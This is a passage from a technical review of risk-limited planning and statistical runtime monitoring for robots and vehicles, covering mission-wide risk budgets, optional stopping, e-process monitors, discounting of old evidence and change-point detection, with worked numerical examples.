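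The method also treats a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle then hits it. This assumption is reasonable in a trailer yard but poor on a motorway.

### Comparing the new plan with the old one

Wang and Gros don't use a budget. In the simplest version of their rule, the system may replace its plan only if, calculated from the current situation, the new plan's remaining risk is no higher than the old plan's. On the racetrack, the old plan's remaining risk after the first curve is zero, so the car must reject the plan to take the second curve at 90 mph.

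A short proof shows that the original limit survives. Let A be the probability of harm before the switch. For each situation s in which the system might find itself at the switch, let P(s) be the probability of reaching s unharmed. Let r(s) be the remaining risk of the old plan from there, and r′(s) that of the new one. The mission risk with the switch is then

A + Σ P(s) × r′(s) ≤ A + Σ P(s) × r(s)

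because r′(s) ≤ r(s) in every situation. The right-hand side is the mission risk of keeping the old plan, which was within the limit. The new plan now takes the place of the old one, and the same argument applies to the next switch, however many there are.

The rule also guarantees that the system always has an acceptable plan, since the old plan passes a comparison with itself.

Wang and Gros assume that the system knows its state and the probabilities of its moves. The proof also works with an unknown parameter, such as the slip probability on the ramp, if s includes all the observations so far and the system averages each risk over the posterior. It does not work if the system compares worst cases. For example, the old plan might have a risk of 1% on a dry ramp and 10% on a wet one, while the new plan has 9% on both. Switching lowers the worst-case risk from 10% to 9% but raises the risk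 on a dry ramp from 1% to 9%.

The full version of the rule gives the planner more freedom by allowing some loss of safety at each switch. The new plan has to keep at least a fraction γ of the old plan's probability of getting to the end safely, and these fractions multiply. In a simulated mission of 11 steps, the first plan had to be at least 98% safe and γ was 0.99 at each of ten switches, so the guaranteed probability of finishing safely was only 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.6%. Estimation errors build up in the same way, so a planner that wrongly accepts a 1% loss ten times ends up with the same guarantee.

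Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe. Wang and Gros attribute the large gap between this rate and the guarantee to their very cautious method of choosing plans, so the simulation does not show how close a less cautious planner using the rule would come to the guarantee.

### When no plan meets the limit

The acceptance rule preserves the mission risk as seen from the start, but the remaining risk during a particular mission can rise far above the limit. Suppose a plan has a mission risk of 4% and the limit is 5%. Shortly after the start, a sensor has a 90% chance of giving a reassuring reading, which lowers the remaining risk to 2%, and a 10% chance of giving a worrying one, which raises it to 22%. The average is still 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%.

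After the worrying reading, the rule accepts any new plan with a risk of up to 22%, but after the reassuring one it accepts only plans with a risk of up to 2%. By contrast, if almost none of a 5% risk budget has been used, the vehicle can accept a plan with a risk of nearly 5% after the reassuring reading, but has to stop after the worrying one if no plan fits the budget. The budget therefore limits the risk along every course the mission might take, while the acceptance rule allows high risks on some courses because the risks are low on others.

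If the original calculation accounted for the worrying reading, as it did here, the original guarantee still holds, and about 4% of such missions end in harm even if none of them stops. If the reading instead shows that the model was wrong, the 4% figure was wrong too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In either case, the vehicle with the worrying reading faces a 22% risk and has to decide what to do. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to methods that still rely at this point on the guarantee made at the start. A low probability of a puncture at the start of a trip doesn't help a driver whose tyre is already flat.

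Their criticism concerns a common way of proving that a planner will always have an acceptable plan. When the measured state allows no acceptable plan, the software plans from a state it predicted earlier. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) contains such a proof. Its planner starts each new plan from the state the last one predicted, so the rest of the old plan always remains acceptable. The resulting limit on mission risk is valid only when the risk is assessed at the start of the mission. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) likewise uses the conditions at the start to prove that a plan exists at every later step.

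In Fiacchini and colleagues' method, the software always plans from the measured state. If no plan keeps the system inside the permitted region with the required probability, the software enlarges the region and applies the probability limit to the enlarged region instead. A penalty in its objective discourages large enlargements, and the researchers prove that, on average, the need to enlarge the region fades over time. Enlarging the region is harmless if the original boundary was two metres from a wall, but not if the boundary was the wall itself.

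In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026), a robot among moving obstacles takes the least risky option when none meets the risk limit. This is sensible if the options include stopping, but it does not make the chosen option safe. In one comparison, replanning helped only modestly because the alternatives had similar risks.

Sometimes the estimated risk rises above the allowed level when it is too late to change the plan. *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (2025) simulates satellites that may have to avoid another object. In the encounters classed as unsafe, there was a 6% probability that the estimated collision risk was below the threshold at the last decision point and rose above it afterwards. A lower threshold would leave more room for such late increases.

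### Planning for later observations

A system can avoid some of these surprises by deciding in advance how it will respond to each observation. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, developed an early planner of this kind. RAO\* is based on execution risk, which is the remaining risk if the system follows a given policy. If p is the probability of immediate harm and p′ is the average execution risk at the next step given no harm now, the execution risk is

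p + (1 − p) × p′

The planner builds a tree of possible actions and observations. For unexplored branches, it uses an estimate that is never higher than the true execution risk. If even this estimate exceeds the limit, the planner can discard the branch without exploring it. RAO\* finds the best policy within the limit, and because that policy covers the whole task, one mission-wide limit is enough. If the system later replans with a fresh limit, the total risk can again exceed what was allowed, as in the racetrack example.

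RAO\* requires a finite list of states, actions and observations, and its search tree grows quickly. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces much of the search with a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a belief. The planner simulates possible futures from the current belief and picks the most rewarding action whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold.

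A strict threshold could leave the planner with no action to choose, so ConstrainedZero adjusts it during the search. Let Δ₀ be the target, such as 1%, and η the step size. If the estimate for the action just explored is above the current threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀). Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.1, each action above the threshold raises it by 9.9 percentage points, and each other action lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The software also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the available actions, and never applies a threshold below the target.

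At least one action therefore always passes. If every action has a failure probability of 8% or more, the threshold rises to at least 8%, and the planner chooses an action as usual. The 1% limit therefore applies only when at least one action meets it. A designer who wants the system to stop or call for help when no action meets the limit would have to add a separate check.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs each:

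| Task | Target | Failures with adjustment | Failures with fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a goal with poor sensors | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding a mid-air collision | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

One possible reason the fixed threshold led to more failures is that the software gives every action above the threshold a score of zero, so when all the actions are above it, the scores no longer favour the safer ones. The results with adjustment are close to the targets, but one failure in 100 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the threshold can make results deviate from the target when the estimates are approximate.

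Zhitnikov and Indelman's later paper, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), keeps probabilistic limits but uses a tree search that the robot can interrupt at any time. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) replaces the limit with a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the average of the worst 10%, and reapplies it at every step. This makes the planner more cautious about rare disasters, but an operator cannot tell from the setting whether the mission risk will stay below 5%.

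### Whether survived risk should count

Suppose two identical trucks reach the same junction with the same information about the traffic. One has just started its task, while the other used most of its risk budget at an earlier junction. A planner that tracks this budget may let the first truck turn and make the second wait.

This looks arbitrary, because turning has the same probability of harm and the same benefit for both trucks. The second truck can't change what happened at the earlier junction, so on this view only the remaining risk should matter.

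*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) plans missions for a drone that makes several flights and recharges on a ground vehicle in between. The probability that either vehicle takes longer than the drone's battery lasts, on any of the flights, has to stay below a limit. When the team replans, the formula for the new limit includes only the remaining flights. This preserves the limit only for those flights, although Fowler and colleagues describe it as preserving the limit for the whole mission. Suppose the limit is 5% and the original plan has five flights with a risk of 1% each. After three flights, the planner may give the last two a combined risk of 5%. If it always did so, the mission risk as seen from the start would be 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95, or 7.8%.

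The opposite view treats the limit as a promise about missions as a whole. If 1,000 cars on the racetrack all renew their 10% limit after the first curve, on average 100 crash at the first curve and 90 at the second. Every car that reaches the second curve has a remaining risk of only 10%, but an operator who promised at most 100 crashes should expect 190. To keep the promise, the cars that survive the first curve must slow down at the second, even though they are in the same situation as cars that start there.

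To keep within a mission-wide risk limit, a planner needs some memory of the past. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) shows that the standard method for finding the best policy, which works backwards from the end of the task, fails for such a limit if the planner considers only the physical state. Adding another variable to the state makes the method work, but it also makes the calculation much harder.

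The right view depends on what the limit is for. If a regulator approved a mission because its total risk was below 5%, the risk already survived has to count, since otherwise the approval was based on a false figure. For a delivery fleet that drives all year, the start of a task is arbitrary, and a limit per hour or per kilometre makes more sense. The operator then has to accept openly that total risk grows with distance driven.

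Counting survived risk can also lead a truck to take risks for little gain near the end of a mission. A truck with most of its budget left at the last junction may use it all to save a few seconds, because the planner's objective does not penalise risk within the budget. To prevent this, the designers would have to include the harm itself in the objective, so that the truck takes a risk only when the time saved is worth it.

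## How often a monitor can look before its alarms stop meaning anything

A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once, raises an alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. If a monitor runs the test on fresh data at each of 100 steps and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Almost every healthy mission would then set off an alarm, so an alarm would give the operator almost no information about whether something is wrong.

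Many monitors repeat the same test on all the data collected so far. Because successive tests share most of their data, the probability of at least one false alarm grows more slowly than it would if each test used only new data. But with a fixed threshold, it still approaches 100% as monitoring continues.

### Why a correct posterior does not drift

Suppose a monitor uses Bayesian updating to recalculate the mission risk after every observation, counting any harm that has already happened. Under the monitor's own model, the average of the next estimate equals the current one, because the possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

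Because the readings do not drift, there is a limit to how often they can climb. Suppose a task starts with a mission risk of 1%, and the operator stops it if the reading ever reaches 10%. The average reading when the task stops or ends is still 1%. If the reading reaches 10% with probability q, those missions contribute at least q × 10% to that average, so q can be at most 10%. Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues' guardrail also relies on, gives the general rule that the chance of ever reaching k times the starting value is at most 1/k, however often the operator checks.

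The true probability can be well below this bound. On the wet ramp, suppose harm means at least two slips in 20 crossings. The designers' prior, Beta(1, 99), gives this a probability of 2.7%, so by Ville's inequality the reading has at most a 27% chance of ever reaching 10%. It actually reaches 10% in 11.9% of missions, nearly always because the robot slips during the first 13 crossings. If the first slip comes later, too few crossings remain for the probability of a second to reach 10%.

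These figures are averages over all the ramps the prior describes. On a ramp where the slip probability is 5%, the reading reaches 10% in about half of missions. If the model is wrong, the bound may not hold.

### The dispute over stopping when the evidence looks good

In statistics, optional stopping means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. A researcher who keeps testing until the result is significant will get false positives far more often than the test's stated rate. Bayesians have long claimed that their methods do not have this problem, and the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended the claim with a simulation in 2014.

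*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) describes the simulation and repeats part of it. The data come from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Its mean is zero under the null hypothesis and is drawn at random from a standard bell curve under the alternative. The software generates 20,000 data sets under each hypothesis and calculates the posterior odds for each set. Among the sets with odds of, say, 3.5 to 1 for the alternative, about 3.5 times as many came from the alternative as from the null, so the odds were calibrated.

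Rouder then added optional stopping. Each run continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample reached 25 observations. The odds were just as well calibrated as before.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) gives a short proof that explains this result. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null, so every data sequence with a Bayes factor of 3.5 is 3.5 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The same is therefore true of any collection of such sequences, and a stopping rule only affects which sequences are in the collection.

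De Heide and Grünwald accept Rouder's simulation but object to his conclusion. Rouder drew the true mean from the prior, so he showed only that the odds are right on average over that prior. An average can hide large errors in particular cases. In the ramp example, after a slip on the third crossing, the posterior gives a 26.6% chance of another slip in the remaining 17 crossings. The actual chance is 15.7% if the ramp's slip probability is 1% per crossing and 58.2% if it is 5%.

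Calibration on average is enough for someone whose prior expresses what they believe. But many researchers use default priors, chosen for convenience, and want to know how the method performs at particular true values. De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into four types, from harmless to severely problematic. In the harmless cases, the odds are calibrated for every value of a parameter that both hypotheses share, such as an unknown noise level. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that even then the stopping rule has to meet a condition. In one common test, researchers may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20. Some other default priors change with the planned stopping rule, and the proof of calibration does not apply to them.

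Early stopping can also produce false positives when the null is exactly true. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, simulated tosses of a fair coin. One rule stopped as soon as the 95% posterior interval for the probability of heads was entirely inside or outside the range from 45% to 55%. This rule classified the fair coin as biased in about 6% of runs, because a few unusual early tosses can push a wide interval out of the range.

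Kazin's remedy is to wait until the interval is also no more than eight percentage points wide, which takes about 600 tosses. This rule produced no false positives and left only 2% of runs undecided. The delay matters little to a researcher, but a robot would be carrying out a possibly dangerous plan while it waited.

### Two guarantees for one alarm

Both sides can be right because they have different guarantees in mind. Take the version of the ramp where the slip probability is 1% in 90% of missions and 5% in the other 10%. A monitor raises an alarm once the 5% value has become more probable than the 1% value. This requires a Bayes factor of 9, which in a mission of 20 crossings means two slips. In 1,000 missions, the expected results are:

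| Ramp | Missions with an alarm | Missions without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slip probability 1% (900 missions) | 15 | 885 |
| Slip probability 5% (100 missions) | 26 | 74 |

Rouder's claim is about missions with an alarm. At each alarm, the monitor's probability of a slippery ramp is above 50%, and 63% of the alarms do come from slippery ramps. The frequentist guarantee covers missions on good ramps, where Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate to 1/9, or 11%, and the actual rate is 1.7%.

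Now suppose the designers were mistaken and every ramp has a slip probability of 1%. In 1,000 missions, about 17 alarms go off, all false, so the monitor's posterior is badly calibrated. But the false-alarm rate is still 1.7%, because it does not depend on how common slippery ramps are. Neither guarantee helps with the 74 missions in the earlier case where the ramp was slippery and the alarm never went off.

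Hendriksen and colleagues identify another meaning of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping, which is that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. For example, the posterior after two clean crossings and a slip is Beta(2, 101) whether the designers planned to stop after three crossings or after the first slip. This holds as long as the prior does not depend on the stopping rule, but designers cannot infer from it how often the monitor will be wrong.

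### Trying again until the estimate passes

Optional stopping at least keeps all the data. A safety check can go wrong more simply, by discarding a failed result and running again.

Suppose a plan has a true risk of 7.8% and the limit is 5%. The software estimates the risk by simulating 100 possible futures, and the plan passes if no more than five end in harm. This plan has a 20% chance of passing. If the software runs 100 new simulations each time the plan fails, the plan has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing within ten tries, although its true risk is still 7.8%.

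Pooling all 1,000 simulations into one estimate would reduce the plan's chance of passing to less than 0.1%. The designers also have to set the number of simulations in advance, since otherwise the software could stop at the first batch that happened to look good.

The same bias arises when a planner tests ten different plans once each. If all ten have a true risk of 7.8%, there is again an 89% chance that at least one passes, and the planner will choose from those whose estimates were too low. Running a new set of simulations on the chosen plan gives an unbiased estimate, provided the planner does not switch to another plan each time one fails this second test.

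### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, such as "this ramp has a slip probability of 1%". It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop, as long as that decision uses only what has happened so far. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to get richer.

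Let M be the current value and α the acceptable probability of a false alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. To see why this works, suppose the hypothesis is true and M reaches 1/α with probability q. If the operator stops at that point, or otherwise at the end of the mission, the average of M is at most 1. The runs with an alarm contribute at least q × 1/α to that average, so

q/α ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ α

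For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. The monitor can check M after every step without using up any of the 5%.

In the ramp example, the Bayes factor M for a slip probability of 5% against 1% is an e-process. Each slip multiplies M by 5, and each clean crossing multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the slip probability really is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the expected value of M stays the same.

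| Crossing | Outcome | M afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Clean | 0.92 |
| 3 | Slip | 4.60 |
| 4 to 6 | Clean | 4.07 |
| 7 | Slip | 20.3 (alarm) |

If the second slip had come one crossing later, M would have reached only 19.5. Long runs of clean crossings also make the monitor slower. After 100 of them, M is down to 0.016, and it would take five slips in quick succession to reach 20.

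The gambler may change the bet before each step, as long as the average multiplier under the hypothesis never exceeds 1. The limit on false alarms therefore holds for every such betting strategy, but a monitor with a better strategy detects problems sooner. Two research groups published monitors in October 2026 that choose the bets in different ways.

### A monitor for learned barriers

The barrier functions described earlier give a valid bound only if their value does not rise on average. A function that a neural network has learned from data may not meet this condition, or may stop meeting it once the surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test that condition while the system runs. At each step they multiply M by

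1 + λ × (new barrier value − old barrier value)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the new value. With λ at 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 multiplies M by 1.2. If the barrier value does not rise on average, the multiplier averages at most 1. Keeping λ at or below 1 divided by the old barrier value ensures that M never becomes negative.

The monitor sets λ from recent changes in the barrier value, giving the latest ones more weight. λ is larger when the value has been rising steadily and zero when it has been falling, so the monitor doesn't lose evidence during quiet periods. A simpler monitor with λ always at its maximum would raise an alarm when the barrier value reached 20 times its starting value. With a starting value of 0.05, the alarm would come only at 1, the minimum value in the unsafe region.

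The method needs no model of the system's dynamics, but it must observe the state at every step, and the barrier and the controller must stay fixed during a run. The 5% limit applies to each run separately, so false alarms can still accumulate over many runs. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the runs when this matters. Dividing it equally over 100 runs raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000, which slows detection.

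They simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. In two systems with valid barriers, the false-alarm rate from the worst starting state was 0.9%. In two systems with invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the simpler monitor. Detection was slow, though, and in one of the invalid cases M took about 300 steps to reach the threshold.

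Designers can change the threshold during a run. Starting it higher prevents alarms caused by early fluctuations. Starting it below 1/α gives earlier warnings but weakens the guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove that no fixed schedule avoids this trade-off.

They tested the options on a simulated robot arm whose controller turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotating the arm's movement commands by 90° or pushing its hand with a constant force. Each alarm stopped the arm. The table gives results for 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds, with α at 10%. The false-alarm limits come from their formula.

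| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs in which the arm left its permitted area |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 |

The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. With the lowest threshold, alarms that came before the arm would have left its area typically came 2.6 seconds ahead. But under some faults, the arm left its area within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before the monitor could gather enough evidence.

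An alarm from this monitor means that the barrier has lost its statistical support, which does not necessarily mean the system is in danger. In one of the two systems with an invalid barrier, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. In the other, 43% of runs became unsafe without a monitor, and stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 23%.

### A monitor for a range of models

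*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests the model of the system directly. Its models give a range for each transition probability, like the interval models described earlier. A bet is fair if its average payoff is at most 1 under every set of probabilities within the ranges. The limit on false alarms therefore holds whichever of these probabilities are true, even if they change from step to step.

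In their example, a robot moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability of 65% to 85%, and otherwise the robot slips to the left. In reality, a wind that the model omits raises the success rate to 95%. The monitor bets on success, multiplying M by 1.1 if the robot goes right and by 0.4 if it goes left. This is fair, because even at the top of the permitted range the average is

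0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

With the wind, the logarithm of M grows by an average of 0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4, or 0.045 per step. For M to reach 20, its logarithm has to grow by ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 67 steps. Lowering α, the limit on false alarms, from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold fiftyfold, to 1,000, but only lengthens the delay to about 154 steps.

A bolder bet can be worse. A bet that multiplies M by 1/0.85 for a move to the right and by zero for a move to the left is also fair, and with the wind it multiplies M by 1.12 on average. But the first slip to the left reduces M to zero permanently.

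In practice, the monitor does not know about the wind and has to learn which bets work. How long this takes depends on the information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues compared four monitors on a line of 13 cells, with a robot that chose to go left 90% of the time:

| Information used for the bets | Average steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities (for reference) | 130 |
| The robot's coordinates | 350 |
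| Only the probabilities that the model predicts | 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The wind is the same everywhere, so a monitor that uses coordinates can combine evidence from all the cells, while the slowest monitor has to estimate the wind separately in each one. The researchers' own monitor divides its starting wealth among 300 betting strategies to avoid relying on a single guess. The wealth of the strategies that suit the real system grows and soon makes up most of the total.

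The researchers tested the monitors on 925 combinations of simulated system and model, running each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps. When the model was correct, false-alarm rates stayed below 5% in every case. They compared detection on the runs where a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their monitor missed 5.0% of these, one using only the predicted probabilities missed 15.8%, and one with separate estimates for each state missed 21.5%.

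Kurečka and colleagues write that "validity alone says nothing about detection." A monitor that always multiplies M by 1 never raises a false alarm because it never raises any alarm. Monitors can also have less obvious blind spots. If the robot on the windy line goes left and right equally often, the errors in the model's predictions cancel out. Outcomes that the model expects 25% of the time do occur 25% of the time overall, so a monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities cannot detect the wind.

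The alarm also does not distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. A wind that pushed the robot away from a cliff would set it off as readily as one that pushed it towards the edge. The monitor cannot detect a dangerous change if the new probabilities are still within the model's ranges.

### A threshold set by simulation

*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) describes a monitor for systems that keep running after an alarm and may recover, such as a hospital whose results have got worse. After each observation, the monitor calculates the posterior probability that the system is currently working normally, and it signals a problem when this probability falls below a threshold.

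Ross points out that a posterior threshold does not by itself fix the rate of false alarms, so he sets the threshold by simulation. In the main experiment, the observations are the times between failures, and 50 observations from normal operation serve as the baseline. The software simulates 1,000 sequences of 200 observations without any fault and chooses 0.485, the threshold that gives an average of one false signal per sequence.

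This is a much weaker guarantee than an e-process gives. Over 2,000 healthy observations, Ross's monitor would produce about ten false signals if the rate stayed the same, while an e-process with α at 5% has at most a 5% chance of producing any. The calibration also relies on the simulated data resembling the real system. In return, the monitor reacts quickly. When the failure rate rose from 10 to 40 per unit of time, it signalled after 6.5 observations on average, compared with 8.2 for a standard method. It also detected a return to normal after about 4.6 observations, whereas the two e-process monitors only raise alarms.

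With only five observations of normal operation and an inaccurate prior, calibration lowered the threshold to 0.035, and the average delay increased to 17 observations. Detection also depends on the prior for the failure rate after a fault. Ross used a prior in which faults raise the failure rate to about 40. When the rate fell from 10 to 5, the monitor missed the change in 76.9% of runs, although false signals were about as common as before. He suggests a broader prior, or a mixture of several, when both increases and decreases matter.

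## When the world changes and old evidence misleads

The Bayesian updates described so far treat the ramp's slip probability as unknown but constant, so a crossing from last month counts as much as one from today. If the probability changes, the old crossings keep the estimate close to the old value. The more of them the robot has recorded, the longer its estimate takes to approach the new one.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 clean crossings. Its belief moves from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(1, 1099), which has a mean of 0.09%, and its estimated risk of a slip in the next 20 crossings is 1.8%. Then ice raises the slip probability to 10%, so the true risk is 88%. After n further crossings, the average posterior mean is

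(1 + 0.1n) / (1,100 + n)

This estimate rises above 5% only after about 1,080 crossings, by which time the robot has slipped about 108 times. If the robot had encountered the ice on its first day, the estimate would have passed 5% after about 80 crossings.

### Ageing old observations

The software can react faster if it gives each observation less weight as it ages. If every new crossing reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, an observation loses half its weight in about 34 crossings, and the total weight of the record never exceeds that of 50 new observations. Ignoring the prior, the average estimate after n crossings on ice is 0.1 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ), which passes 5% after 35 crossings.

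Discounting old evidence makes the estimate noisier. If the slip probability stays at 1%, the discounted estimate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, compared with 0.3 points for a plain average of 1,000 crossings. Each slip adds about two points to the discounted estimate, so three slips in quick succession would take it past 5% even if the ramp had not changed.

Ageing also makes rare events hard to estimate, because after 300 crossings a slip has only 0.2% of its original weight. If the true rate is one slip in 1,000 crossings, the discounted estimate is too low about 86% of the time and far too high just after a slip. No single discount rate suits every parameter, since ice can form in minutes while the rubber on a robot's foot wears down over months.

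### The formula in the dressing robot

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* uses ageing so that the robot's estimates can follow changes in the user's behaviour. One such estimate is the probability that the robot can free a snagged garment by itself. After k observations the estimate is

c₀/(c₀ + k) × p₀ + k/(c₀ + k) × A

where p₀ is the prior estimate, c₀ is its weight and A is the weighted average of the observations. An observation made at time t has the weight α^−(now − t), with α at 1 or above. For the ramp, a discount of 2% per crossing means an α of about 1.02.

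Ageing affects only the average A. The weight the formula gives A depends on k, the raw number of observations, including those that ageing has made negligible. The table applies the formula to the ramp, with p₀ = 1% and c₀ = 100 crossings, and compares it with two alternatives.

| Method | Estimate after 1,000 clean crossings | Estimate after 10 slips in 500 crossings, then 500 clean ones | Crossings on ice before the average estimate passes 5% |
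|---|---|---|---|
| No ageing | 0.09% | 1.0% | 1,080 |
| Dressing formula (raw count) | 0.09% | 0.09% | 39 |
| Same formula with the discounted count | 0.67% | 0.67% | Never |

The dressing formula reacts quickly to the ice, but the third column shows a serious weakness. The ten early slips now barely affect A, yet the formula still treats all 1,000 crossings as a reason to ignore the prior, even though A is only about as precise as a plain average of 100 crossings. The estimate is therefore as low as if the robot had never slipped.

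Replacing k with the sum of the discounted weights removes this inconsistency, but the data can then never count for more than 50 crossings. The prior counts for 100, so on ice the estimate levels off at 4%. Designers who use the discounted count therefore need a weaker prior. With a prior worth ten crossings, the estimate would pass 5% after 43 crossings on ice.

Pauses also cause trouble. While the robot stands idle, all the weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels out in the average, so the estimate stays the same. But after a long pause, the first new observation carries almost all the weight in A. If the robot had 1,000 old crossings on record and slipped on the first crossing after the pause, the formula would give a slip probability of about 91%.

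The paper's evaluation calculates how the risk of an undetected snag and the chance of recovery depend on the transition probabilities. It does not run the estimator on data whose probabilities change, so it does not test the ageing.

### Fixed windows

A simpler method is to keep only the latest observations, such as the last 100 crossings, and weight them equally. The resulting estimate is about as noisy as the one from the 2% discount. On ice, the average estimate takes 50 crossings to reach 5%, compared with 35 for discounting, because the early clean crossings keep their full weight until they leave the window. After 100 crossings, however, the window contains only data from the ice, while discounting still gives 13% of the weight to older data.

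A window can also make the estimate fall even though the ramp is no safer. If the window covers the last 100 crossings and contains one slip, the observed rate drops from 1% to zero when that slip becomes the 101st most recent crossing.

### Finding the moment of change

Ageing and windows discard old evidence all the time, even when nothing has changed, whereas a change-point detector tries to discard it only when the data suggest a change. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) adds such a detector to the sets-of-priors estimator that Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues later used in the chain-cleaning mission.

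Earlier Bayesian detectors of this type repeated a slow analysis after every observation. The new method starts the analysis only when the estimator's interval widens. Suppose the experts put a probability between p₁ and p₂ and give their estimates the weight of N₁ to N₂ observations. After n real observations, the width of the interval is

N₂(p₂ − p₁)/(N₂ + n) + Δ × n(N₂ − N₁)/((N₁ + n)(N₂ + n))

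where Δ is how far the observed frequency lies outside the experts' range. The second term accounts for the widening, seen earlier, when data contradict the experts.

For each point at which the change could have happened, the analysis then fits one frequency to the earlier observations and another to the later ones, and calculates how probable the whole record would be. If 1,000 clean crossings are followed by five slips in the next 50, the record is about five million times as probable with a change after the thousandth crossing as with a single fitted frequency throughout. The software draws thousands of samples of the possible change point and averages them to estimate when the change happened.

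The reset discards the old prior but keeps the observations made since the estimated change. The software uses these observations to set a new range and weight for the prior, then runs the estimator on them again from the change point. This counts the same observations twice, so the corrected intervals may be narrower than the data justify.

Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on simulated sequences in which the true probability started at 0.3 and the experts' range was 0.2 to 0.4:

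| True probability | Change at observation | Detected at | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| Rises to 0.7 | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| Rises to 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
| Rises to 0.4 | 500 | Missed | – |
| Rises to 0.7, then returns to 0.3 | 500 and 900 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
| Rises to 0.7, then returns to 0.3 | 500 and 600 | Both missed | – |
| Climbs gradually to 0.7 | 500 to 900 | 1,003 | 651 |
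| Stays at 0.3 | – | No alarm | – |

The method located sudden changes accurately but detected them late. Most of the delay comes from the trigger, which uses the average of all the data. If the probability rises from 0.3 to b after x observations, that average passes 0.4 after roughly

0.1x / (b − 0.4)

further observations. For the first three rows this gives 167, 33 and 500, close to the actual delays of 190, 31 and 476. The delay is proportional to x, so the same rise to 0.7 after 5,000 observations would take about 1,670 more to detect. A long record therefore slows this trigger just as it slows the ordinary posterior.

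Making the trigger more sensitive let the method detect some of the changes it had missed. With a window of 500 observations, it detected the rise to 0.4, though only after 424 observations. With narrower and weaker priors, it detected the brief rise to 0.7 but missed the return. With both adjustments, it raised four false alarms on the sequence that never changed. The researchers consider these harmless because the interval still contained the true probability almost all the time. A false alarm can do more harm when the hazard is rare, because the reset may discard the only failures on record.

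In another simulation, an underwater vehicle's sensor slowed from six readings per second to two, 300 seconds into the mission. The software detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299 seconds. Verification with the new rate showed that the vehicle no longer met its requirement of 20 accurate readings per ten metres, so it needed another sensor configuration. Because the software had estimated when the change happened, the vehicle could also return and resurvey the stretch it had covered with too few readings.

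### One slip or a new regime

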